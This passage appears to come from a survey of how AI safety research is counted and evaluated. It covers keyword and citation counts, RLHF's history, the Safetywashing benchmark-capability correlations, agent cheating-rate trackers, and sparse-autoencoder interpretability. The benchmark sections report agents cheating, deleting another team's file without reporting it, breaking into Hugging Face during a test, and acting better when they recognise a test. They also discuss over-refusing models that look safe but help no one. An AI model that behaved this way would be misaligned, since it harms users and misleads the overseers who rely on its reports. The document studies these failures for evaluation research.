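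The definition also excludes research agendas, and papers that mainly reframe a problem or pose questions for later work are less likely to qualify. Much of the work on hard problems takes these forms, so the largest count of safety research is a poor guide to whether the field has neglected those problems.

Besides the combined search, the compiler ran separate searches for 23 topics, and adding up their results gives a badly inflated total. A paper on using human feedback to train chatbots to be honest could match the searches for honesty, human feedback and alignment, and be counted three times. Some topics fall entirely within others. The compiler also widened the searches while building the dataset, from exact phrases to lists of synonyms, and attributes much of the apparent jump in the topic counts to this change. Dropping "interpretability" as a standalone term from the search for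 that topic cut its count severalfold.

Searching for a topic by name can also miss earlier work on it. The search for "agent foundations" finds almost nothing before 2024, although MIRI had been doing this kind of theory for about a decade by then. The results therefore make the topic look new, even though the complaint is that it has faded.

A language model can classify abstracts without matching an exact phrase, but its results still depend on how authors describe their work. Suppose a team published a method for defending image classifiers in 2019 and adapted it to chatbots in 2025. The model might file the older paper under reliability and the newer one under safety, partly because the newer abstract mentions dangerous misuse. This kind of count can also miss papers. *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* used GPT-4o to suggest categories, and a commenter said it had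 missed about half of Google DeepMind's papers on one topic. The researchers replied that they had checked the model's categories by hand, but that check would not recover a paper that never entered the sample.

A paper's citations are harder to adjust than its abstract. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started from about 350 known safety papers and collected roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of them. Claude judged about 3,000 of those to be clearly about safety. The combined keyword search found 7,672 papers from 2021 to 2025 alone. Relabeled papers could account for some of the difference, because their authors may use the field's vocabulary without citing its literature. But the citation search also misses new topics that have little to do with the original 350 papers, and Claude left out papers it was unsure about.

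Even the field's share of AI research depends on which papers make up the total. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI, or about 12%. That is six times ETO's share and twice the share at the 2025 conferences, but all three figures could be right because they use different totals.

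### Which topics dominate

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed the mostly peer-reviewed literature up to November 2023. They searched two databases for papers that combined an AI term with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for some stage in a system's life, such as design or deployment. The search found 2,666 papers, and they added 117 more by following references from 11 influential papers. They screened these down to 383, which they read and sorted by the risk each one addressed.

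The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and outliers, such as classifiers that fail when some training labels are wrong. The smallest group dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as AI that tampers with its own reward or resists correction, and included the few papers on existential risk. The reviewers conclude that AI safety continues older traditions of engineering safety and that people are wrong to equate it with existential risk.

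Their method favours that conclusion. A search for "robust" will find a lot of research on robustness, and they left out forums such as LessWrong, where much of the work on hard problems appears (they acknowledge this gap). They also excluded papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI. That rule is sensible for a review, but someone relabelling their work could meet it by rewriting the introduction.

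For a larger study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) expanded the safety collection to 1,780 papers by adding work from 35 safety organisations and laboratories and from individual researchers. They compared it with 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. One of the two researchers assigned each paper up to three categories after reading only its title and abstract. The most common safety topic was now misspecification, meaning poor design choices, models that fit their training data too closely, and unreliable benchmarks. Almost four fifths of the papers were new to the collection and the categories had also changed, so this result doesn't show that the field had moved on from noisy data.

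The study also measured how similar the two fields' abstracts were each year. Safety abstracts became more like the average ethics abstract, while ethics abstracts did not move towards safety in the same way. Safety researchers may have taken up questions from ethics, or only its vocabulary. The study notes that AI writing tools may also be making all abstracts sound alike. Because the study compares whole fields, it can't show whether any one researcher changed.

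The conference count is the best guide to recent topics. Of its 2,328 safety papers, 457 concern training models to behave as intended, 298 adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to fool a model) and 286 red-teaming. Interpretability is the only larger topic. Scheming and deception has 34 papers, and agent foundations has 27, or about 1%. Conference counts underrepresent theory published on forums, but they also miss some practical work. AI control, one of the most prominent subjects in recent calls for proposals, has only nine papers.

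The same count included these papers' ties to a list of safety organisations and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a tie. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available text did, or 16%. Grants from the field's own funders therefore can't have paid directly for most of the growth. The search misses perhaps a tenth of affiliations and recognises only organisations on its list, but correcting for that would not change the conclusion. Money could still have influenced the other 84% indirectly, if authors hoped for a safety grant or a job at an AI company. Or they may have had no interest in the money and found that chatbots which lie or obey attackers made a good research subject.

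If outsiders wrote most of the new papers, they don't seem to have come mainly from AI ethics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant matches. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms and 609 both. They also found that 83% of co-authoring collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics.

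They also report that a small group of well-connected authors connects the two camps. The top 5% of authors lie on 88% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86%, so nearly all of this concentration comes from how AI researchers collaborate in general. Their author scores are more useful here. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the sample, 51% had used both kinds of term. Some may have moved from one field to the other, but the scores combine all of an author's papers from 2020 to 2025, so they don't show which terms came first.

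### How RLHF left the safety field

Research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has kept growing while the method's connection to safety has weakened. In RLHF, developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to train a second model, called a reward model, which then scores the first model's answers during training. The compiler's search for RLHF and closely related methods found 25 papers from 2021, 275 from 2023 and 1,777 from 2025.

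Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015, as an approach to alignment, and began working on it full-time at OpenAI in 2017. Irving's team had it working on language models by 2019. After Irving left, Christiano took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for products, and some colleagues began applying it to them. Most of the papers came after ChatGPT showed in late 2022 what such a product could do. This is close to the reverse of relabeling, because the method stayed much the same while many of the people who took it up had no reason to call it safety research.

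Researchers disagree about whether RLHF was ever safety research. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) argues that researchers need to build the simple solution before they can study how it fails, because few people will work on a speculative flaw in a method that nobody has used. He also argues that RLHF supplied something more ambitious proposals such as debate would need, a way for a model to learn from expensive human judgments. He adds that RLHF turned out to handle problems that some earlier alignment theory had addressed, which helped show which difficulties remained.

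Critics in the comments argued that RLHF had made chatbots commercially viable and so sped up the race to build more powerful AI. The most persistent critic attributed about $10 billion of extra AI investment to ChatGPT, and at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF. As evidence, the critic pointed to Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which was hostile to some users and, by an outsider's guess, had been trained without RLHF.

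Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but was probably happy to accept it once it was clear that the critic meant an addition to total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion. They still disagreed about the effect, but by less than their opening comments suggested. Christiano thought releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and the critic thought eight to sixteen.

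Christiano also argued that other people would soon have developed RLHF anyway. A commenter replied that, if so, the safety researchers had achieved nothing by doing it first. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, as it does in most of science. That is fair, but timing matters for the harm as well as the benefit. The critic recalled earlier conversations in which people had defended working on RLHF because nobody else was likely to do it. Christiano conceded that it was a serious mistake to expect debate and similar methods to start working on models about a hundredth of the size they needed. Christiano thinks the strongest objection is that researchers could have worked on something else while waiting for larger models.

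This argument is mostly about whether RLHF did harm, but research can count as safety work because of its purpose and still do harm. Christiano's own essay offers a good test for whether RLHF research counts. He writes that improving RLHF is not automatically alignment research, and that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. The work of 2017 to 2020 came with such an argument. A 2025 paper on how models learn to mislead their human raters would probably pass too. A paper that makes the training cheaper or the answers more popular would not, though a keyword search counts both kinds. The term is also loose. Some researchers use "RLHF" for one particular algorithm, and others use it for any training that rewards a model according to people's judgments.

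Whether RLHF papers count as safety work greatly affects the field's apparent growth. If every RLHF paper also matched the combined safety search, removing them would leave 326 papers in 2021 and 2,036 in 2025, about a sixfold rise. If none of them matched, adding them would give 376 and 5,590, about a fifteenfold rise.

### Following the same authors

Someone would have to follow the same researchers over time to distinguish relabeling from redirection. They would compare the papers each researcher published in the several years before and after receiving safety funding, and check whether the methods, datasets and citations changed along with the keywords.

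Two hypothetical researchers worked on image classifiers and then won safety grants. Before the grant, each cited research on robustness 90 times and research on deception by language models 10 times. Afterwards, researcher A cited them 80 and 20 times, and researcher B 20 and 80 times. The formula that Hill and colleagues applied to journals also works for topics. It measures change as 1 minus the cosine between the before and after citation vectors. For A, the cosine is (90 × 80 + 10 × 20) divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths, or 0.99, so the change is 0.01. For B, the cosine is 0.35 and the change is 0.65.

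| | Researcher A | Researcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts with safety terms, before and after | 10%, then 80% | 10%, then 80% |
| Change in topics cited (0 is none, 1 is complete) | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Later datasets already used before the grant | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Likely explanation | Relabeling | Redirection |

A keyword count would treat the two as identical. The other measures show that A mostly changed the wording and B changed the research.

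The test also needs a comparison group, preferably applicants who just missed a grant. Suppose 40 of 100 funded researchers change direction as B did, and so do 15 of 100 rejected ones. The grants account for about 25 of the 40 changes, because the other 15 would probably have happened anyway. Comparing keywords in the same way would show how much of the new vocabulary had become fashionable regardless of the grants. The "before" period should end when the funder announces the call, before anyone starts writing a proposal.

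Changes in datasets and citations could be misleading signs of a move towards safety research. Language models replaced image classifiers across much of AI after 2022, so many researchers changed both without making that move. Authors can also easily add a few safety papers to an introduction, so the references in the methods section are more informative. The best check would be for other researchers to read the methods and results without the title, abstract and introduction, and judge whether the experiments address a new question.

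Short careers are a harder problem for the test. In Roytburg and Miller's sample, 78% of authors had only one paper. Some will have a longer record in other subjects, which the test could use, but students have no earlier work to compare. The test would therefore be most informative about established researchers, who have the most old work to rename.

Nobody appears to have done this for AI safety. Mancuso and Broström's Swedish study came close, but it compared only the text of papers. Much of the data needed to study AI safety this way already exists. Roytburg and Miller's method could score each author for each year, and the conference count records which papers acknowledge a safety funder, though it does not yet include an analysis of citations. The study would also need a list of rejected applicants, which only funders have. The researchers behind the 41 shortlisted proposals that the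 Alignment Project turned down would make a good comparison group once they and the funded researchers have had a few years to publish.

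## Testing whether safety benchmarks measure safety

Counting papers shows how many researchers use the safety label, but not whether their results have much to do with safety. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. Researchers can check a safety benchmark more directly by testing whether it only ranks models by how capable they are. If it does, a developer can raise a model's safety score by making the model bigger. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) ran this check on dozens of benchmarks. The title is the paper's term for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

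### The method

Ren and colleagues began with a table of 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as school maths problems, medical exam questions and common-sense puzzles. They rescaled each test to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that no test counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.

They then chose weights for the 12 tests so that the models' weighted totals differed as much as possible. The squares of the weights had to add up to 1, because otherwise scaling up the weights would always increase the differences. Statisticians call this weighted total the first principal component, and each model's total is its capability score. The score captured 71% of the variation in the table, because models that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

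The last step uses Spearman's rank correlation to compare two rankings of the same models, one by capability score and one by safety score. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. With *n* models and no ties, it equals 1 − 6*S* / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks.

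Here are five invented models with two capability tests and two safety tests:

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capability score (rank) | Truthfulness (rank) | Jailbreak resistance (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | −1.58 (5) | 35 (4) | 70 (2) |
| B | 50 | 20 | −1.37 (4) | 30 (5) | 40 (5) |
| C | 60 | 50 | 0.00 (3) | 45 (3) | 90 (1) |
| D | 70 | 60 | 0.79 (2) | 70 (1) | 50 (4) |
| E | 80 | 90 | 2.15 (1) | 60 (2) | 60 (3) |

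Because there are only two capability tests and their scores rise together, the tests get equal weight, and the capability score is the sum of the two rescaled results divided by √2. Model E is 1.41 standard deviations above average in knowledge and 1.63 above in maths, so its capability score is 2.15.

For truthfulness, the squared rank differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. For jailbreak resistance, they add up to 22, so the correlation is −0.1. In this example, a developer could expect a more capable model to score better on truthfulness, but not on jailbreak resistance.

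A correlation of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of the truthfulness score is capability. It also ignores the size of the differences between scores, because it compares only their ranks. If the five truthfulness scores had been 60.1, 60.2, 60.3, 60.4 and 60.5, in the same order as capability, the correlation would have been 1 even though the scores barely rose with capability.

### Which benchmarks tracked capability

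The 12 capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation tracks capability about as closely as another capability test would. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 0.89 |
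| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| ANLI | Copes with sentences chosen to fool older models | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other chatbots | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
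| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests in disguise | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids ruthless behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

By their reckoning, around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. The team can't easily be accused of protecting its own work. Most of its members were at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Dan Hendrycks, who proposed the study and decided how to present it, had also led the creation of ETHICS, one of the benchmarks that came out worst. (WMDP and the test behind the jailbreak results, which came out better, have some of the same creators.)

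The results often depended on how researchers scored a test. When models answered the TruthfulQA questions in their own words, the correlation between truthfulness and capability was only 0.33, partly because "I have no comment" counts as truthful. The correlation rose to 0.73 when the scoring also required answers to be informative.

Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and the choice of score affects what a calibration benchmark measures. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The first model scores 0.09 and the second 0.24, because the Brier score depends on accuracy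 as well as calibration. Across chat models, Brier scores on one test had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on the same test. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20, though on another test it was 0.48, above the study's cutoff for "low".

A sample of 26 models is enough to make the high correlations fairly secure, but not the ones near the cutoff. By a standard approximation, a measured correlation of 0.40 could come from a true value between about 0 and 0.7. Even that range is too narrow, because eight of the 26 models belonged to one family, Qwen 1.5, and models in a family share much of their training.

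The sample also covered an unusually wide range of models. The largest had 360 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the smallest, which probably had trouble following many of the questions. Such a wide range tends to raise correlations, so a company choosing between this year's leading models might find much weaker ones. The coefficients describe 26 openly available models, all from 2024 or earlier.

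### What a correlation can mean

The simplest explanation for a high correlation between a safety benchmark and capability is that the benchmark is a capability test labeled as a safety test. GPQA is plainly a capability test, since it consists of hard science questions, but oversight researchers use it to measure how much methods such as debate help a weak judge. If the judge answers 50% of the questions correctly alone and 65% after hearing two AI systems debate, the 15-point gain measures the debate method. Ren and colleagues correlated models' raw scores with capability, and a raw score can track capability closely even if the gain from debate doesn't.

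"Safetywashing" argues that rules about the proper use of benchmarks rarely last. Early research on image classifiers that fail on blurred or noisy pictures used measures that controlled for general accuracy, but later researchers dropped them. Google reported one part of a bias test called BBQ as a safety result for its Gemma models, although the test's creators had included that part only for comparison. Scores on that part had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, so this is a documented case of a company labeling a capability result as a safety result, whatever its reasons.

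A high correlation can also mean that greater capability improves the aspect of safety being measured. An agent that misreads an instruction to delete duplicate files may destroy someone's work, and an agent that reads better will do so less often. Companies would probably make this improvement without a donor's help. Ren and colleagues therefore advise safety researchers to choose problems that will remain as models improve.

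Wealthy developers might also train larger models and spend more on safety, which would raise both capability and safety scores without either causing the other. The study offers some evidence on this because it also tested 27 base models, which have not yet been trained as chatbots. TruthfulQA scores still had a 0.70 correlation with capability among these models, so chatbot safety training can't explain most of it. For human-written jailbreaks, however, the correlation between resistance and capability was −0.79 among base models but only −0.31 among chat models. This fits the idea that chatbot training teaches models to refuse in a way that extra capability alone doesn't.

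Low correlations are just as ambiguous. A benchmark that scored models at random would have a correlation of about zero with capability and would measure nothing. Noise in a real benchmark also lowers the correlation. If only a quarter of the variation in a safety score is real and the rest is chance, a true correlation of 0.8 will show up as about 0.8 × √0.25 = 0.4, which is the study's cutoff. The correlation can also be low because scores bunch together. Most models scored close to 100% on MoralChoice, a test of moral decisions, which left little variation for capability or anything else to explain.

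Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. But they also recommend that researchers design benchmarks with low correlations, and a funder who required this for grants could reward noisy tests. It would be safer to also check whether a test gives similar results when repeated and whether it predicts behaviour outside the test.

Strong negative correlations also need careful interpretation. More capable models get worse safety scores on WMDP, which tests for knowledge useful in making weapons, and this correlation is almost as strong as any in the study. A developer therefore can't improve its score by building a more capable model, which makes the test hard to use for safetywashing. But a company could still look safe on it by releasing a weak model. The test is most useful for comparing a model before and after someone tries to remove the dangerous knowledge.

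The study's correlations don't support its conclusion that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research. They show that tests of whether people like a chatbot's answers mostly measure capability, but alignment theorists worry about failures that such tests can't detect. The study also left out interpretability and other areas without established benchmarks. An audit of benchmarks can't show whether research on hard problems is going well or has lost people to easier topics, because hard problems by definition have no agreed measure of progress.

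The study by Ren and colleagues can't show why anyone chose a benchmark, because it contains no data on grants or motives. They suggest that capability work gets labeled as safety because famous safety researchers did it, because companies want good publicity, or because applicants want to appeal to grantmakers. All three explanations are plausible, but researchers may also have had innocent reasons. When Stephanie Lin and colleagues introduced TruthfulQA in 2021, the largest models they tested were generally the least truthful, so they had good reason to think it measured something that scale wouldn't fix. A researcher who kept using it after larger models began to score better may have wanted money, or just results that others could compare with their own. A comparison of funded and rejected applicants could test the grant explanation if it also tracked which benchmarks they used before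 and after the call for proposals.

### Newer models and benchmarks

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, came close to repeating the study on newer models. They ran four safety benchmarks for agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks) on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. They measured capability with two tests, GPQA and a broad exam called MMLU.

One of the benchmarks, R-Judge, tests whether a model can read records of what agents did and pick out the unsafe ones. Its main score correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, about as high as the worst cases from 2024, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared correlated at only 0.16. Another flaw in the main score is that a program that answered "unsafe" every time would get 0.69, because about 53% of the records are unsafe. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with usable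 results.

AgentHarm, another of the four, gives agents harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that also labelled 96% of R-Judge's harmless records unsafe, got the best score. It may have refused the harmful tasks or been too weak to complete them. However, Wang and colleagues found that models with good AgentHarm scores also tended to resist jailbreaks, with a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for capability. Both tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests, so the correlation is evidence that AgentHarm measures this, but not that it measures safety in general.

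Other recent benchmarks also correlate less with capability than many older ones did. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives agents simulated dangerous tools and records how readily they use them. Models' safety scores on this test had a correlation of about 0.10 with their ratings on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Ren and colleagues had examined that leaderboard as an alignment benchmark. A year later, researchers were using it as a standard measure of capability, which supports Ren and colleagues' view that it tracks capability.

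*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compared ten leading models in ten languages. Models resisted attacks better where their MMLU scores were higher, with a correlation of 0.47. The correlation fell to 0.03 after the researchers removed each model's and each language's average, so a model unusually good at exam questions in a particular language was no harder to attack in that language. This is good evidence that fluency alone doesn't produce safety. It doesn't contradict the 2024 results, though, because removing each model's average also removes the differences between models that Ren and colleagues studied.

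A weak or negative relationship can come from models that refuse too much. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) tested whether models adjust their answers for users to whom ordinary advice could be dangerous, and found that the safer models were generally less helpful. A model that refused every request would get a perfect safety score but help no one, so a safety result is more informative alongside a test of helpfulness.

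### How often agents cheat

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its own safety tests. One of the 17 benchmarks in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. For example, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. Gray Swan has tested 20 models, and these are some of the results from its tracker and from Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026):

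| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

This benchmark may track capability too. Some of the most capable models available are among those that cheat least, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheats less than its predecessor, perhaps because a strong agent can finish the task honestly. But the seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, so the cause could equally be how those two companies train their models. They had an obvious reason to work on cheating after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to beat a cybersecurity benchmark.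 Some models may also recognise the test and behave better than they would in real use.

Twenty models are too few to choose between these explanations. If the models were independent, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.45 before chance became an unlikely explanation, and with seven models it would have to reach about 0.79. Models from the same company are not independent, so the real thresholds are higher. Wang and colleagues' first seven models suggested a trade-off between two of the safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. They also found that, among models of similar capability, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in a test of blackmail and leaking, and more than half in a jailbreak test.

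The individual rates are also uncertain. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could be due to chance, but its lead over Grok 4.7 is too large to be chance. The models' ranking also depends on the hazard tested. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting hidden instructions planted in the material an agent reads.

Cheating is difficult to measure. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) warns that people and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting it, and instead plants loopholes in the tests so that software can detect when an agent uses one. Britain's AISI treats its cheating rates as minimum estimates because its AI monitor may miss cases. NIST, the American standards institute, likewise describes its figures as what its tool detected. If more capable agents hide their cheating better, tests that rely on a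 judge will make them look more honest than they are.

Benchmark results also depend on the instructions models are given. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity tasks. Under the ordinary prompt, agents cheated or tried to in 33% of attempts. A prompt that listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened failure cut this to 8.5%, but raised the rate for four of the models. A company could therefore move a long way up a ranking based on cheating rates by changing a standard instruction, without changing its model's capabilities.

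Cheating can inflate the capability scores that the 2024 method relies on. In the same audit, models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% honestly, and cheating had inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold. If the capability tests also allow cheating, the models that cheat most will look more capable than they are, and capability will appear to make models less honest. To apply the method to cheating, researchers would need capability tests that agents can't cheat on, and several models from each developer. A developer could get a clearer answer from a single model by publishing its cheating rate and capability scores before and after training it against cheating.

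## Mechanistic interpretability as a possible bandwagon

Ren and colleagues left interpretability out of their audit because it had no established benchmarks. For years its researchers had no agreed way to tell whether their tools worked, yet about nineteen times as many papers appeared in 2025 as in 2020. This makes interpretability a good place to look for Fujimura's signs of a bandwagon.

Engineers can write down every calculation a neural network performs, but they don't know why those calculations produce the behaviour they see, as Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* explains. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a network compute and how they combine. This appeals as safety work because, if a model gave reassuring answers while pursuing some other goal, people might find evidence of this in its internal activity.

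### Sparse autoencoders

The natural unit to study is the neuron, which combines many inputs into one number, called its activation. But researchers found neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous, in an image model called InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network representing more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over several neurons.

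A network with two neurons could represent three concepts as directions: (1, 0) for cats, (−0.5, 0.87) for cars and (−0.5, −0.87) for rivers. The table shows the neurons' activations when one concept is present at strength 2.

| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Features for cats, cars, rivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 2 | 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Cars | −1 | 1.73 | 0, 2, 0 |
| Rivers | −1 | −1.73 | 0, 0, 2 |

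Neuron 1 reacts to all three concepts, so anyone who studied it alone would be confused. Each feature in the last column reacts to only one concept.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to produce a column like that. It computes features *f* = max(0, *Wx* + *b*) from the activations *x*, and a reconstruction *x̂* = *Vf* + *c* from the features. Training adjusts *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* to minimise ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …). The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to use only a few at a time. In the example, *W* holds the three directions and *b* is zero. For cars, multiplying (−1, 1.73) by each direction gives −1, 2 and −1, and replacing the negative numbers with zero leaves 0, 2, 0.

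This works cleanly only when concepts rarely appear together. If cats and cars are both present at strength 2, the neurons' activations are (1, 1.73), and the same weights give a strength of 1 for each concept, half the true value.

Real autoencoders have thousands of features or more, and nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to compare them with, so researchers mostly reported how accurately the autoencoder reconstructed the model's activity and how few features it needed.

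### How fast the area grew

The person who compiled the list of the field's grants also counted papers on mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders or probing (training a simple classifier to detect some property from a network's activity).

| Year | Matching papers | As a percentage of papers matching safety phrases |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | no figure |
| 2021 | 69 | 20% |
| 2022 | 81 | 19% |
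| 2023 | 125 | 14% |
| 2024 | 257 | 12% |
| 2025 | 657 | 17% |

Interpretability grew no faster than AI safety as a whole between 2021 and 2025, and until 2024 it grew more slowly. The percentages are only a rough guide to its share, since some interpretability papers may not match the safety phrases. The count starts low partly because the term "mechanistic interpretability" was new in 2020.

Mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind for the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2025. Nanda helped found the field and also wrote guides for newcomers. His *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* describes a weekend project in which the newcomer watches a video, copies a demonstration of free software into an online notebook with a free processor, and chooses from a list of 200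 open problems. Apollo Research, a nonprofit, later published a newer list and called earlier ones "very useful for people breaking into the field".

A project could be very small. *Do we need sparsity afterall?* reports about 20 hours of experiments on the neurons of a small Google model, done over eight days for an application to train under Nanda at MATS. Few projects that short would make a publishable paper, but a beginner could find out within two weeks whether they liked the work and were any good at it.

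### A theory with ready-made tools

Superposition gave researchers a reason to build new tools. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) described resolving superposition as "on the critical path" to understanding whole models. In October 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* argued that the neuron was the wrong unit for human understanding. It used a sparse autoencoder to split a small language model's activity into features that were easier to understand.

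Others quickly followed. Scaling up autoencoders and studying their basic science became the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, and in July 2024 the company released Gemma Scope, a free set of trained autoencoders for its Gemma models. Goodfire, a start-up, trained an autoencoder for a Meta model in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* and used its features to change what the model wrote. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) lists 11 follow-ups to Anthropic's work from 2024 alone.

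This was a standardized package by Fujimura's definition. The theory explained why neurons looked confusing, the autoencoder offered a remedy, and newcomers could download free feature sets instead of training an autoencoder themselves, much as cancer laboratories had been able to get gene probes from suppliers instead of spending a year on cloning. A cancer laboratory could then use its probe to test whether a particular gene was altered in a tumour. But a student who downloaded a feature labelled "deception" could read the texts that activated it and had no comparable way to check that the model itself used such a concept.

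### What "mechanistic" came to mean

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" while at OpenAI to distinguish his team's work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's answer. By 2024, the term had four meanings, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. The narrow technical meaning is research that finds the internal causes of a model's behaviour, and the broad technical meaning is any study of a model's internals. The other two meanings are any work produced by one particular community, and all interpretability research.

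Suppose a language researcher found in 2019 that one layer of a model contains information about grammar, but didn't test whether the model uses this information. The study would count as mechanistic in the broad technical sense and in the sense that covers all interpretability. It would not count in the sense that requires causal evidence, or in the sense that requires the author to belong to the mechanistic interpretability community.

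Language-processing researchers had published interpretability studies since 2016, and their workshop, first held in 2018, soon became one of the most popular at their conferences. They already probed layers, studied single neurons and intervened on networks to test causes. When Olah and several colleagues, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models in 2021, they continued this field's aims and methods. The people who joined them often came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning altogether, because they feared AI might cause a catastrophe. These newcomers mostly shared results on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops, where many of the language-processing researchers never saw them.

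The boundary between mechanistic and non-mechanistic interpretability became arbitrary. In one guide, Nanda classed activation patching (copying activity from one run of a model into another to see what changes) as mechanistic, but classed the paper he credited with the technique as non-mechanistic.

Saphra and Wiegreffe, who had both published in the older field, think many of its members have since adopted the name "mechanistic interpretability" because it attracts more energy and resources. They write, "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." If those researchers kept their questions and methods, they were relabeling their work. But the evidence is mostly social media posts and personal knowledge of the two communities, and nobody has counted how many people adopted the name. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the area, says academics have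 not broadly adopted the term. Both claims could be true if some laboratories took it up while most ignored it.

The split between the communities also harmed the research. Around 2018 and 2019, language researchers found that many probes seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from trained networks, and they learned to compare every result with a simple baseline. Researchers working on autoencoders were slow to do the same.

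### Google DeepMind's tests

The comparisons came in early 2025. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on autoencoder features and found that these performed worse than simple baselines. They also remarked that researchers had published few negative results before, even though autoencoders had been the area's "hot topic" for a year and a half, as *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* points out.

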